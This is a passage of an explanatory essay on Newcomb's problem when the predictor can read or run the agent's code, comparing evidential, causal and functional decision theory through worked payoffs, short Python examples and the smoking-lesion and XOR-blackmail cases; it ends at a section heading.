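# Who or what is the decision-maker in Newcomb's problem when the predictor can read the agent's source code

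## What changes in Newcomb's problem when the predictor can read the agent's code?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent with certain beliefs and goals ought to choose. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a predictor with an excellent record forecasts the choice, then puts the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing or leaves the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows everything about the arrangement except the forecast.

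| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick restated the two arguments in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), a Scientific American column that Martin Gardner handed over to him. The expected-utility argument is that one should one-box, because one-boxers almost certainly leave with the million and two-boxers almost certainly leave with $1,000. The dominance argument is that one should two-box, because the money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either case. Of the first 148 readers who wrote in with an answer, 89 would one-box and 37 would two-box, while the rest proposed cheating or rejected the set-up. Philosophers leaned mildly the other way in a 2020 survey, with 39.0% favouring two-boxing and 31.2% one-boxing.

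Nozick left the predictor's method open, suggesting that the predictor might be God or a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brains. If the agent is a computer program and the predictor has its code, the prediction is no longer mysterious, since anyone with the code and enough time can work out what the program will do. But it becomes harder to say whose choice the predictor is forecasting, because the program facing the boxes may be one of several copies, and the predictor may be running another copy.

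### Two rules for choosing

Most of the debate is between two theories. In both, the agent should pick the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The theories differ in which probability they use.

Evidential decision theory (EDT): EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Causal decision theory (CDT): EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

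Here *a* is an act, *o* runs over the possible outcomes, and U(o) is the value of an outcome, which in this problem is the money the agent receives. P(o | a) is the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given that the agent does *a*. It is defined only if the agent gives *a* some chance of happening. An act can be evidence for an outcome without influencing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. Heads on one toss is evidence that the next will land heads too, though the first toss does not affect the second.

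The "do" in CDT's formula removes evidence of that sort. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, explains it through a list of equations, each giving the causes of one variable. Evaluating do(a) means deleting the equation for the act, setting the act to *a*, and recomputing only what lies causally downstream. The calculation leaves out whatever normally leads the agent to act one way or the other (its character or its code). The contents of the opaque box are not downstream of the act, so they do not change.

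MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, distinguish EDT from CDT by the data one would have to collect. For EDT, it is enough to observe similar agents and record their choices and payoffs. For CDT, one would run a randomised trial, assigning one-boxing or two-boxing from outside in a way the predictor could not foresee. Both groups would find the opaque box full equally often, so the two-boxers would come out $1,000 ahead on average.

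Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, work the case of a predictor who is right 99% of the time. EDT's sums are these:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An EDT agent therefore one-boxes. Under CDT, if the box is full with probability *p*, one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The act does not alter *p*, so a CDT agent two-boxes whatever the value of *p*.

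Under EDT, one-boxing is the better choice whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005, which is far below 99%. Let R be that accuracy, the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. One-boxing is worth R × 1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000, which simplifies to 1,001,000 − R × 1,000,000. The two are equal when R is 0.5005, so a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough to make the theories disagree. Many of Gardner's readers found this cutoff themselves. It depends only on the ratio of the two prizes, and Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, points out that if the larger prize were only ten times the smaller, any accuracy above 0.55 would be enough. Nozick had presumed that everybody would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6. Neal doubts this, and under EDT one-boxing is worth $600,000 at that accuracy and two-boxing $401,000.

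### Three ways to forecast a choice

Neither formula contains anything about how the predictor works. The method matters because it settles what the forecast is tied to.

One method uses statistics about similar people. Neal describes a predictor who sorts participants into categories by ordinary facts about them and forecasts whichever choice was more common among earlier members of each category. Suppose half of the participants come from groups in which 80% one-box and the other half from groups in which 20% do. The forecast is then right for 80% of the one-boxers and 80% of the two-boxers, well above the threshold, although the predictor doesn't know how any particular participant reasons.

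Accuracy of this sort can disappear once participants know enough about themselves. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy, and she is. If she also knows that nearly all such students two-box, she can infer that the opaque box is empty before she decides. Her choice is then no further evidence about what the box contains, so even EDT recommends taking both boxes. EDT and CDT disagree only if the predictor's accuracy holds given everything the agent knows, including what it knows about itself.

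A predictor with the source code can also deduce from it what the program must return. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor's representation of the agent to be a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a simulation, and notes are enough for a short program. No method works for all programs, however. Yanofsky, in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* (2006), cites the standard result that no procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function. For the same reason, a predictor can't have a general test for whether a program matches one that always one-boxes. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem needs only one program's answer in one situation.

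If the agent's program is certain to finish, the predictor can learn its choice by running the code. Engineers design digital computers so that one machine can copy another's state exactly, and Neal shows how a predictor could exploit this. A program is deterministic if its code, stored memory and inputs together determine its output. The predictor can copy such a program's code and memory, give the copy the same inputs and run it on a faster machine. Barring a hardware fault, the copy makes the same choice as the original, and the predictor can read off that choice before the original begins to deliberate.

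The environment must be closed so that the original and the copy receive the same inputs. A camera on the outside world, a clock or a physical source of random numbers could give the original something that the copy never received, and a small difference may be enough to change the choice. If a program chose by tossing a fair coin that the predictor couldn't foresee, the predictor would be right only 50% of the time, just under the threshold. Nozick blocked this strategy by stipulating that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to randomise. Randomness generated inside the agent doesn't prevent prediction, because the copy can reproduce it. Neal imagines someone who one-boxes if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. A good enough simulation of that person would do the same sum, even though the choice may feel like a coin toss to them.

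People are much harder to copy. Under classical physics, one could in principle measure every molecule in a person and calculate what happens next, but the "no-cloning" theorem of quantum mechanics rules out duplicating an unknown quantum state without disturbing it. Neal concludes that a perfect simulation of a person is impossible even in principle. A very good one may still be possible if thought depends only on coarser features of the brain, but nobody yet knows whether it does. Neal guesses that a simulated person would closely resemble the original but, for some people, would have a significant chance of choosing differently, perhaps because a stray memory surfaced or a pencil lead broke in the middle of a calculation. Scott Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), calls the prediction task "you-complete" because a predictor who could do it reliably would need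 a simulation so detailed that it amounted to another copy of you, in which case you might be the copy.

Determinism alone would not make people predictable. Nozick remarked in Gardner's column that laws might fix every event and yet be impossible for any computer to calculate. This obstacle does not arise when the agent is a program, because a program's behaviour is itself a computation.

MacDermott and colleagues think this is why such problems bear on AI systems more than on people. Humans rarely meet exact copies of themselves or near-infallible predictors, whereas other agents can duplicate or inspect an AI system's source code, or the numerical weights that do the same job in a trained model. Neal, however, treats the case of a digital participant as separate from the standard problem, which is about how humans should decide, and thinks it unclear whether the right choice for an AI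 is also right for a person.

Even a perfect forecast does not settle the disagreement between EDT and CDT. With R at 1, EDT values taking one box at $1,000,000 and taking both at $1,000, while CDT still favours taking both by $1,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists hold that certainty reduces the problem to a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,000. Causal decision theorists reply that the one-boxer would still have done better by taking both. Access to the code does change the link between forecast and choice. Under the statistical method, the forecast is correlated with the choice because the agent resembles other people, whereas a predictor who has read or run the code relies on facts about the agent's own program.

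### Code, algorithm, policy and running instance

"This very program" can mean several things. Here is an agent for Newcomb's problem in five lines of the programming language Python:

```
def choose(observation):
    value_one = 0.99 * 1000000
    value_two = 0.01 * 1001000 + 0.99 * 1000
    if value_one > value_two: return "one-box"
    return "two-box"
```

The program works out EDT's two sums, finds that 990,000 is more than 11,000 and returns "one-box".

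Its source code is the text above. Renaming "value_one" to "x" throughout would change the source code but not what the program does.

The agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does after each possible observation. These five lines don't use the observation, so the policy is to one-box whatever the agent sees. A shorter program that only returns "one-box" has the same policy, and someone who saw only inputs and outputs couldn't tell the two apart.

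An algorithm is the method a program uses to get from input to output, and as most people understand the term, these two programs use different algorithms. The long program chooses by comparing two sums, which the short one doesn't do. If the large prize shrinks to $900 and the programmer updates the numbers in the second and third lines, one-boxing is worth $891 and two-boxing $1,009, so the long program two-boxes. The short program has no numbers to update, so it still one-boxes.

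Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no exact test determines how much two programs can differ and still count as the same algorithm. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version takes remainders, which for 48 and 18 are 12, 6 and then 0, so the answer is 6. The other subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal, which takes four subtractions here and also gives 6. People can reasonably disagree about whether these are one algorithm or two. The difference disappears on a very simple computer that divides by repeated subtraction.

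A later paper with the same main title, *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), explains why the two easy tests fail. Requiring identical code is too strict if renaming a variable shouldn't matter, and requiring only identical input and output is too loose, because it equates a fast method with a brute-force search that reaches the same answers. The paper proposes measuring a distance between programs instead of using a yes-or-no test. In Newcomb's problem, the set of things that run the agent's algorithm may therefore have no sharp boundary, while the set of things with the same policy has one.

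A running instance is one execution of the code, on a particular machine at a particular time. If the five lines run on two computers, there are two instances of one source code. A predictor who runs the code to make the forecast also creates an instance, earlier than the one that faces the boxes. In MacDermott and colleagues' account, the source code compiles into a policy, and the policy and the agent's observations together determine the decision. In their diagram of Newcomb's problem, the forecast depends on the policy. CDT's "do" intervenes on the decision without changing the policy, so the forecast stays the same.

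### The candidates

In the case of the five-line program, there are at least six possible answers to the question of who chose to one-box. The most familiar is the instance at the boxes, the single run whose output determines which boxes the agent takes. It could also be the algorithm, the comparison of two sums that gives the same result wherever it is carried out. A third candidate is the policy, which covers every observation the agent might make, including those it never will. If the predictor ran the code, the answer could be the simulation that returned "one-box" before the predictor filled the opaque box. It could also be the designer, who wrote the five lines and might have written others. Finally, it could be the whole set of similar agents, which includes every copy and near-copy whose choice is correlated with this agent's.

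## Is the decision-maker the agent at the moment of choice?

Under both EDT and CDT, the decision-maker is the agent at the boxes. Each theory's formula evaluates a single act, *a*, which one agent performs at one time. The predictor, the boxes and any copies of the agent are part of the world in which the agent acts. For the five-line program, the decision-maker is the instance at the boxes, and its decision is the single output it returns there.

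### The act as evidence and as intervention

EDT treats the agent's act as evidence, which can bear on the past as well as the future, while CDT treats it as an intervention, which can affect only the future.

EDT and CDT disagree about the smoking lesion problem, which Brian Skyrms published in 1980. In it, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. If the agent treats smoking as a sure sign of the lesion, EDT values refraining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000, the same figures as in Newcomb's problem. CDT values smoking $1,000 higher than refraining, because refraining would not remove the lesion. Most philosophers side with CDT here, and two-boxers say that one-boxing is the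 same mistake as refraining, since leaving $1,000 behind does not put a million in the other box. Yudkowsky and Soares think philosophers should drop the case, because if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking would no longer be correlated with the lesion.

Treating the act as evidence causes a different problem for an agent that knows its own code. If the agent is certain that it will one-box, two-boxing has probability zero and EDT's formula leaves its value undefined, so the agent one-boxes. For the same reason, an agent that is certain it will two-box does so. Wolfgang Spohn pointed out in 1977 that such beliefs can lead an EDT agent to choose any option.

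Leaving the agent a little doubt about what it will choose doesn't help, as Yudkowsky and Soares show with a choice between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray flips the agent's choice, and the agent must then pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. An EDT agent that expects to take the $1 treats taking the $100 as evidence that a ray has hit it. It therefore values taking the $100 at −$900 and takes the $1, as it expected. A CDT agent takes the $100 because it sets the act directly in its model, regardless of what it expected to do.

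### The dominance argument

Two-boxers rely mainly on an argument that needs no probabilities:

1. When the agent chooses, the opaque box already holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and the choice cannot change which.
2. If the box is full, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000.
3. If the box is empty, taking both yields $1,000 and taking one yields nothing.
4. In each case, then, the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both.
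5. If one act is better than another in every possible state of the world, and the agent's choice does not affect which state is actual, it is rational to choose the better act.
6. The agent should therefore take both boxes.

The argument has no premise about the predictor's accuracy. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, whose 1978 version became standard, held that it works unchanged against a perfect predictor.

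Step 5 needs its condition about influence. *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger 2019) describes a game in which lifting the lid off the $1,000 opens a trap door 99% of the time, dropping the million out of reach. The million is there at the start, but a player who goes for the $1,000 first can expect only $11,000. Causal decision theorists would leave the $1,000 alone, since lifting the lid causes the loss. Viger and colleagues think Newcomb's problem is much closer to this game than two-boxers allow. Two-boxers can answer that in Newcomb's problem nothing happens to the million when the agent reaches for the second box.

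Yudkowsky and Soares object to step 4. What the agent would have received by acting otherwise depends on what else would have been different, and the argument changes the act while holding the forecast fixed. If the predictor is perfect, this means comparing each possible outcome with an impossible one, because nobody ever leaves with $1,001,000 or with nothing. They liken changing only the act to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

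Other rules for imagining alternatives give other results. FDT treats the decision as the output of a function, so the forecast changes to match the choice, and switching to two boxes loses money. Under EDT's rule, refraining "dominates" smoking in the lesion case. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that every theory has its own notion of dominance, so the two-boxers' argument only restates CDT.

Their use of the word is loose. For EDT they count an act as dominant if it has the higher expected value, whereas the original argument compares the acts state by state. But the same point can be made state by state, by dividing up the possibilities differently:

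| | Forecast is correct | Forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Now neither act is better in both columns, and at 99% accuracy one-boxing is again worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. An evidential decision theorist can accept these columns, because the choice is no evidence about whether the forecast is correct. A causal decision theorist rejects them, because if the box is full, taking the second box as well would make the forecast wrong. So the evidential theorist takes the condition in step 5 to require that the choice not be evidence about the state, while the causal theorist takes it to require that the choice not cause the state.

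The dominance argument still explains what CDT recommends and why, but it will persuade only someone who already thinks that causal influence is what matters in choosing. A two-boxer can accept all of this and still hold that view. To defeat the argument, one-boxers need a separate reason to reject CDT's way of imagining alternatives. The reason Yudkowsky and Soares rely on most is that one-boxers end up richer.

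Viger and colleagues offer another reason. Suppose the contestant falls ill after the predictor has examined her, and a friend plays instead. The dominance argument applies unchanged to the friend. Viger and colleagues agree that the friend should take both boxes, but they think an argument that applies equally to both players leaves out the predictor. A causal decision theorist would reply that the argument should treat them alike, because neither can affect what is in the box.

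### Can a program choose if its code fixes the output?

Both sides have assumed that the agent could take either option. But the five-line program always returns "one-box", as anyone who reads its code can see. According to Neal, the philosopher J. L. Mackie held in 1977 that asking what to do in Newcomb's problem is "idle" if the agent's existing character determines the choice. Mackie weakened this claim for agents whose character leaves the choice partly open, in which case the predictor can't be perfect. A deterministic program in a closed environment leaves nothing open, so on Mackie's view the question should be completely idle.

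In the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009), the computer scientist Gary Drescher argues that an agent can make a choice even if its action was already determined. He describes a simulated world in which the program fixes every event from the start. An agent stands between a piece of fruit and a cliff, works out what would happen if it moved each way, ranks the results and moves towards the fruit. Drescher calls that computation a choice. Similarly, a computer really does add up a list of numbers even though the total was already fixed.

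Drescher's argument seems right for the five-line program. The code determines the output through the comparison in its fourth line. A program that skipped the comparison because the answer was already settled would be a different program and might return something else. Mackie's question is pointless only for an onlooker who already knows the answer.

For Drescher, a choice can also concern things it doesn't cause. Suppose the universe is deterministic, and call a past state of it a "P-state" if the laws of physics imply that Drescher's right hand is up a billion years later. By raising the hand now, Drescher can make sure the universe was in a P-state a billion years ago. Nothing about the past changes, and no influence travels backwards. Yet someone who wanted the universe to have been in a P-state would be silly to keep the hand down because the past is fixed, since in a deterministic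 universe the hand's movement is just as fixed. Drescher treats the million the same way and one-boxes.

A causal decision theorist can accept that determined agents make choices but still reject this last step. The hand-raising case nevertheless challenges CDT, because the laws of nature take the predictor's place and the prediction cannot fail. Adam Elga has developed a formal challenge to CDT, and Fusco (2023) defends the theory against it, partly by examining whether laws should count as predictors. Yudkowsky and Soares add that CDT has no advantage over its rivals regarding control, since a deterministic CDT agent comparing two acts also imagines itself doing something its code rules out.

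### Is Newcomb's problem a real decision problem?

Richard Jeffrey, who for most of his career held that decision theory doesn't need causal notions, came to think that Newcomb's problem is not a decision at all. In 2004 he compared it to M. C. Escher's staircase, which keeps climbing yet returns to where it began. According to Joyce's *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2006), Jeffrey's reason was that the agent has too much evidence about how its acts and the state of the boxes are correlated to regard its choice as the cause of what it gets, and so it can't see itself as choosing freely.

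Joyce is a causal decision theorist and wants to keep the problem, which he considers a counterexample to EDT. He replies that beliefs about one's own immediate acts differ from other beliefs because they are closely tied to the causes of those acts. If an agent becomes convinced that she will take both boxes, her conviction is strong new evidence that she will, and it can outweigh any earlier statistics about people like her. While deliberating, she may believe what she likes about her own act, and that is enough for her to see the choice as hers.

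Fernandes objects in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* that this account would make people equally free over beliefs they form in response to evidence, and that it depends on a flawed notion of justification. Joyce's reply also fits a person better than the program. The program's five lines contain no beliefs about its own output, so it has nothing to believe freely. Fernandes finds a more modest idea in all the accounts under discussion, namely that an agent's evidence while deliberating doesn't settle what it will decide. That is true of the program, whose only data are the prizes and the predictor's accuracy.

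Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, defends Jeffrey's late view by arguing that the problem has the form of the Liar paradox ("This sentence is false"). Slezak thinks the predictor is a kind of mirror, so the agent is playing against itself. The agent tries to choose the opposite of what the predictor forecasts, but the predictor forecasts whatever the agent chooses, so the agent is trying to choose the opposite of its own choice. Slezak concludes that there is no right answer and nothing for decision theory to explain.

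The first premise isn't part of Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer would be glad if the predictor had taken her for a one-boxer, but she takes both boxes whatever the forecast was. Slezak's premise instead describes a player whom Viger and colleagues call a "defier". If players could look inside the opaque box before choosing, a defier would take both boxes if it held the million and only the opaque box if it was empty. No predictor could be right about such a player. In the ordinary game the box is closed, and Drescher points out that this is why the simulation doesn't have to predict its own result. A program could still bring the paradox back by trying to simulate the predictor while the predictor simulates it, because neither might ever finish. The five-line program doesn't simulate the predictor. It halts, so the predictor can run it and forecast its choice correctly.

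Slezak's second argument concerns the brain state that the predictor examines. If that state is the decision itself, the forecast came before its own cause. If it is an earlier state, the agent could still decide differently. The second possibility is a worry with people, but not with a deterministic program in a closed environment, because the code and memory that the predictor copies beforehand determine the later choice.

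Slezak also proposes a laboratory version of the game. Electrodes on the scalp can pick up brain activity about 400 milliseconds before a person is conscious of deciding, and a computer could fill or empty the box in that interval. Neal dismisses such set-ups because they leave the player less than half a second to think after the prediction. The puzzle requires plenty of time to deliberate after the box is closed, because otherwise the deliberation itself might cause the prediction.

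### Does the decision start before the prediction?

Spohn accepts that only causal effects matter in choosing an act, and he still one-boxes. In his later work, as Viger and colleagues present it, the agent's decision has been made by the time the predictor examines the agent, and it causes both the forecast and the act at the boxes. On this view, a rational person is "decided early enough to one-box" simply by being rational, and the predictor detects this. Spohn admits that it sounds strange to say that someone is decided on a question they have never thought about.

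Viger and colleagues try to remove the strangeness by treating the decision as a process that begins at the interview with the predictor and ends when the player takes the boxes. They compare it to a golf swing. The follow-through can't affect the ball, which has already left the club, but no golfer can make the first half of a good swing without the second. A golfer with a sore shoulder might reason that the ball will be well or badly hit before the follow-through, so stopping short saves her shoulder either way. If she plays like this, she will keep hitting bad shots. Viger and colleagues think the two-boxer makes the same mistake. A rational person's beliefs and intentions cohere over time, so the choice at the end isn't independent of the state of mind that the predictor examined.

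Their argument depends on the predictor's success being more than luck. If it were only luck, they would take both boxes. They also consider a player who tries to fool the predictor by persuading herself that she will one-box, while planning to switch at the last moment. That plan would leave its own traces, and the predictor could read her as easily as anyone else.

Neal objects that people can reconsider a question and reach quite a different conclusion. A player may walk in sure that she will one-box, think it over with pencil and paper, and take both boxes. Neal means only that this change of mind is free in the everyday sense, not that it must be undetermined. If it is free in that sense, it is odd to say that she had decided before the prediction.

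Deterministic programs can change their minds too. Here is one that does:

```
def choose(observation):
    answer = "one-box"
    if 1001000 > 1000000 and 1000 > 0: answer = "two-box"
    return answer
```

The program starts with one-boxing as its answer. It then compares the two choices as the dominance argument does, first assuming the opaque box is full and then assuming it is empty, and switches to two-boxing. A predictor who stopped the program after its second line and read the variable "answer" would wrongly predict one-boxing. This supports Neal against Spohn, because the program's final answer is not yet in its memory at that point.

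But a predictor who reads all four lines, or runs them to the end, foresees the change of mind. Reconsidering doesn't make the choice independent of the prediction when the predictor has examined the code that produces the reconsideration. Viger and colleagues can therefore accept Neal's point, and they expect players to change their minds several times after the interview.

Viger and colleagues' comparison of a decision to a swing fits a program less well. A swing is one continuous movement, whereas code can sit unused for years before it runs. The code compares nothing until it runs, so stored code is better described as a cause of the decision than as its first part. Viger and colleagues also grant that the final choice doesn't put the million in the box and only reveals what sort of player made it. A causal decision theorist will then ask what the player should do in the part of the process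 that remains.

### Changing the act or changing the theory

Sjölander keeps the two stages apart by giving each its own variable. A is the act, with 0 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing. D is the decision theory that the agent follows. Y is the forecast, with 1 if the predictor expects two-boxing. The agent's payoff is

U = 1,000 × A + 1,000,000 × (1 − Y)

The decision in the ordinary sense is A, and changing A does not change Y. But to rank the theories themselves, Sjölander intervenes on D, asking how well people would do on average if a policy-maker could get them all to follow CDT, or all to follow EDT, perhaps through education.

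Sjölander proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT on this measure if the agents' models of the world are correct and their decision theory affects their payoff only through their acts. Newcomb's problem violates the second condition. The predictor may detect which theory an agent follows, so the theory can affect the prediction, and therefore the payoff, other than through the agent's acts.

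Let *q* be the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. A population of CDT agents averages $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − *q*), and a population of EDT agents averages $1,000,000 × (1 − *q*), where *q* may differ between the two populations. CDT does better only if switching everyone from EDT to CDT raises *q* by less than 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one. If the predictor goes by age and education, switching theories doesn't change *q*, and CDT agents average $1,000 more. If the predictor reads the code and is right 99% of the time, the switch raises *q* from 0.01 to 0.99, and EDT agents average $979,000 more.

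That is also the difference between $990,000 and $11,000 in EDT's original calculation, but here it comes from a causal intervention that someone other than the agent facing the boxes makes before the forecast. A CDT agent can fully accept Sjölander's result, wish its designer had given it a different theory, and still take both boxes.

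## Is the decision-maker the algorithm that the agent runs?

Under CDT and EDT, the question is what the agent at the boxes should do. Under functional decision theory (FDT), the question is what the agent's decision function should return, wherever anyone computes it. The decision function is the mathematical function from beliefs, goals and observations to actions that the agent's code computes. If the predictor computes this function's output before filling the box, and the agent computes it again before choosing, the same output determines both the prediction and the choice. The decision then happens in the predictor's computation as well as in the agent's.

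### One computation in two places

The idea comes from an earlier theory, presented in *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010). The paper describes two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are about to multiply 678 by 987 at the same moment. They are too far apart for a signal to pass between them in time. An observer has inspected both, transistor by transistor, and knows that they work. The observer hasn't calculated the product, but has heard from a reliable source that it is either 669,186 or 669,168.

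The observer should give each number a 50% chance of appearing in Mongolia, and likewise on Neptune. But the two displays are not independent, so a bet that pays $100 if Mongolia shows 669,186 and Neptune shows 669,168 is worth less than 10 cents. If they were independent, that combination would have a 25% chance and the bet would be worth $25.

An ordinary causal graph has trouble explaining why the two calculators' displays are correlated. Two events that don't affect each other are normally correlated only through a common cause, which here might be the factory that made both calculators. But the observer already knows the complete physical state of each machine, which should remove any correlation due to the factory. The observer still doesn't know the result of the multiplication, so Yudkowsky adds a variable for it to the graph, with an arrow to each display. The variable represents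 the observer's uncertainty, and Yudkowsky denies that it commits anyone to numbers existing somewhere in space.

Yudkowsky also distinguishes an algorithm from a computation, which is an algorithm with every input filled in. Multiplication is an algorithm whose results vary with its inputs, while 678 × 987 is a computation and has the same result everywhere. The five-line program from earlier performs one computation when the large prize is $1,000,000 and a different one when it is $900.

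A decision can be treated the same way. Andy's mind runs on a computer, and others can copy it. He enters the experiment at 7 a.m., the predictor runs a copy of it to predict his choice, and Andy chooses at 8 a.m. An onlooker may have no idea what Andy will choose, but expects him and the copy to choose the same thing. The onlooker's graph therefore needs a variable for the result of Andy's deliberation, with arrows to his choice and the copy's.

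Suppose the onlooker is Bob, a causal decision theorist who has watched a thousand games. Whenever a player takes one box, Bob correctly infers that the box is full. On his own turn, he switches to a graph in which his choice has no bearing on the box's contents. Yudkowsky asks why Bob should be a special case. Bob could answer that predicting and choosing are different tasks, and that a chooser, like an experimenter, sets a variable from outside. Yudkowsky grants that someone can accept the graph without accepting any particular rule for acting on it.

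*A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2013) describes timeless decision theory's rule in two steps. The agent first adds a "logical node" to its graph for the output of its own decision algorithm, with arrows to every place where that algorithm runs. It then reasons as in causal decision theory, but intervenes on the logical node instead of the physical act.

Yudkowsky argues that an agent reasoning this way predicts its own prospects better. Suppose the predictor filled the opaque box in 63 of the last 100 games, and a CDT agent therefore puts the chance of a full box at 63%. A third button takes both boxes and places a $100 bet that returns $500 if the opaque box is full. The agent calculates that the bet is worth 0.63 × $500 − $100, or $215. But a good predictor will have foreseen that this agent takes both boxes, so the box is almost certainly empty and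 the agent loses its $100. The agent can avoid the loss by predicting its own choice first and lowering its estimate, though it would still take both boxes.

### Choosing what a function returns

FDT keeps the extra variable and names the relation behind it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of two physical systems "subjunctively depends" on a function when both systems compute it. The systems can differ in design and have no shared history. If humans and aliens discovered arithmetic independently and each built a calculator, the two displays would still depend on the same sum.

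Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator shows, the writing depends on the display both causally and subjunctively. Two things that match only by coincidence are not subjunctively dependent. Suppose the scribe's calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the scribe had bought a green one, the Tokyo calculator would still be pink.

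In the notation used earlier for EDT and CDT, the rule is:

FDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(f(x) = a)) × U(o)

Here *f* is the decision function, *x* is what the agent believes, wants and observes, and f(x) = a means that the function returns *a* for that input. CDT's "do" sets the act, while FDT's sets the function's output and so changes everything that depends on that output.

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time. If the function returns "one-box", the agent takes only the opaque box, which is full with probability 0.99 because the predictor has probably foreseen this choice. The expected payoff is $990,000. If the function returns "two-box", the agent takes both boxes, the opaque box is full with probability 0.01, and the expected payoff is $11,000. The function therefore returns "one-box".

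These figures match EDT's, but they come from an intervention instead of from treating the act as evidence. The five-line program could belong to either kind of agent, since it contains only the two sums and not the reasons for them.

An FDT agent can foresee that it will one-box, so it is 99% sure that the box is full. If that probability stayed fixed, two-boxing would be worth $991,000, which is $1,000 more than one-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the agent is 99% sure only because the function returns "one-box". If we suppose that the agent two-boxes, we must also suppose that the function returns "two-box", and then the chance of a full box is 1%. The agent needn't believe that a signal travels back to the predictor. But a function has only one value for a given input, so one of the two outputs is always mathematically impossible, and FDT still lacks a settled account of how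 to reason from an impossible supposition.

### Why a predictor differs from a lesion

Nozick, in a passage Yudkowsky quotes, challenged one-boxers to explain why they ignore the dominance argument in Newcomb's problem but follow it in cases like the smoking lesion. Gibbard and Harper saw no difference between the two problems, since EDT and CDT each treat them alike. It then seems that a consistent agent must either one-box and refrain from smoking, or two-box and smoke.

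Yudkowsky's reply uses CDT's own standards. If a CDT agent can bind itself to one-boxing before the predictor examines it, it will do so, because the commitment causes the predictor to expect one-boxing and raises the agent's expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000. If the agent is offered the chance to bind itself never to smoke, before any cancer develops, it will refuse, because the commitment would cost it $1,000 and would not remove the lesion. The two problems therefore differ even by CDT's standards, though one can accept this and still say that an agent who has made no commitment should take both boxes.

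In FDT, Newcomb's problem differs from the smoking lesion problem in what depends on the decision function. The predictor computes what the function returns, whereas the lesion causes cancer without computing anything. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the lesion changes the agent's goals, so that an agent with the lesion values smoking at $1,000 and one without it values smoking at −$1. Different goals mean a different decision function, and the agent can't tell which one it is running.

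Suppose the chance of having the lesion is 50% and people without it never smoke. The function that likes smoking compares these values:

- Smoking: 0.5 × ($10,000 + $1,000) + 0.5 × $990,000 = $500,500
- Refraining: 0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × $990,000 = $500,000

The $10,000 comes from a 1% chance of avoiding a cancer that would cost the agent $1,000,000, and the $990,000 comes from a 99% chance. Neither amount depends on the function's output. Smoking adds $1,000 in the half of cases where this function controls the agent, so FDT recommends smoking.

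The case is odd because the agent has to be ignorant of its own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares get a cleaner contrast with EDT from "XOR blackmail", which Soares and Benja Fallenstein devised in 2015. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. A perfect predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. The letter explains these conditions.

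Once she has the letter, paying would be proof that the house is sound, so EDT recommends paying. Knowing her own code would not change this, because paying remains good news even if she is fairly sure that she will pay. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing. Her function affects when she receives the letter but not whether the house has termites. Suppose 1% of houses have termites. If her function returns "pay", she receives the letter whenever the house is sound, and her average loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,990. If it returns "refuse", her average loss is $10,000.

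### One graph for three theories

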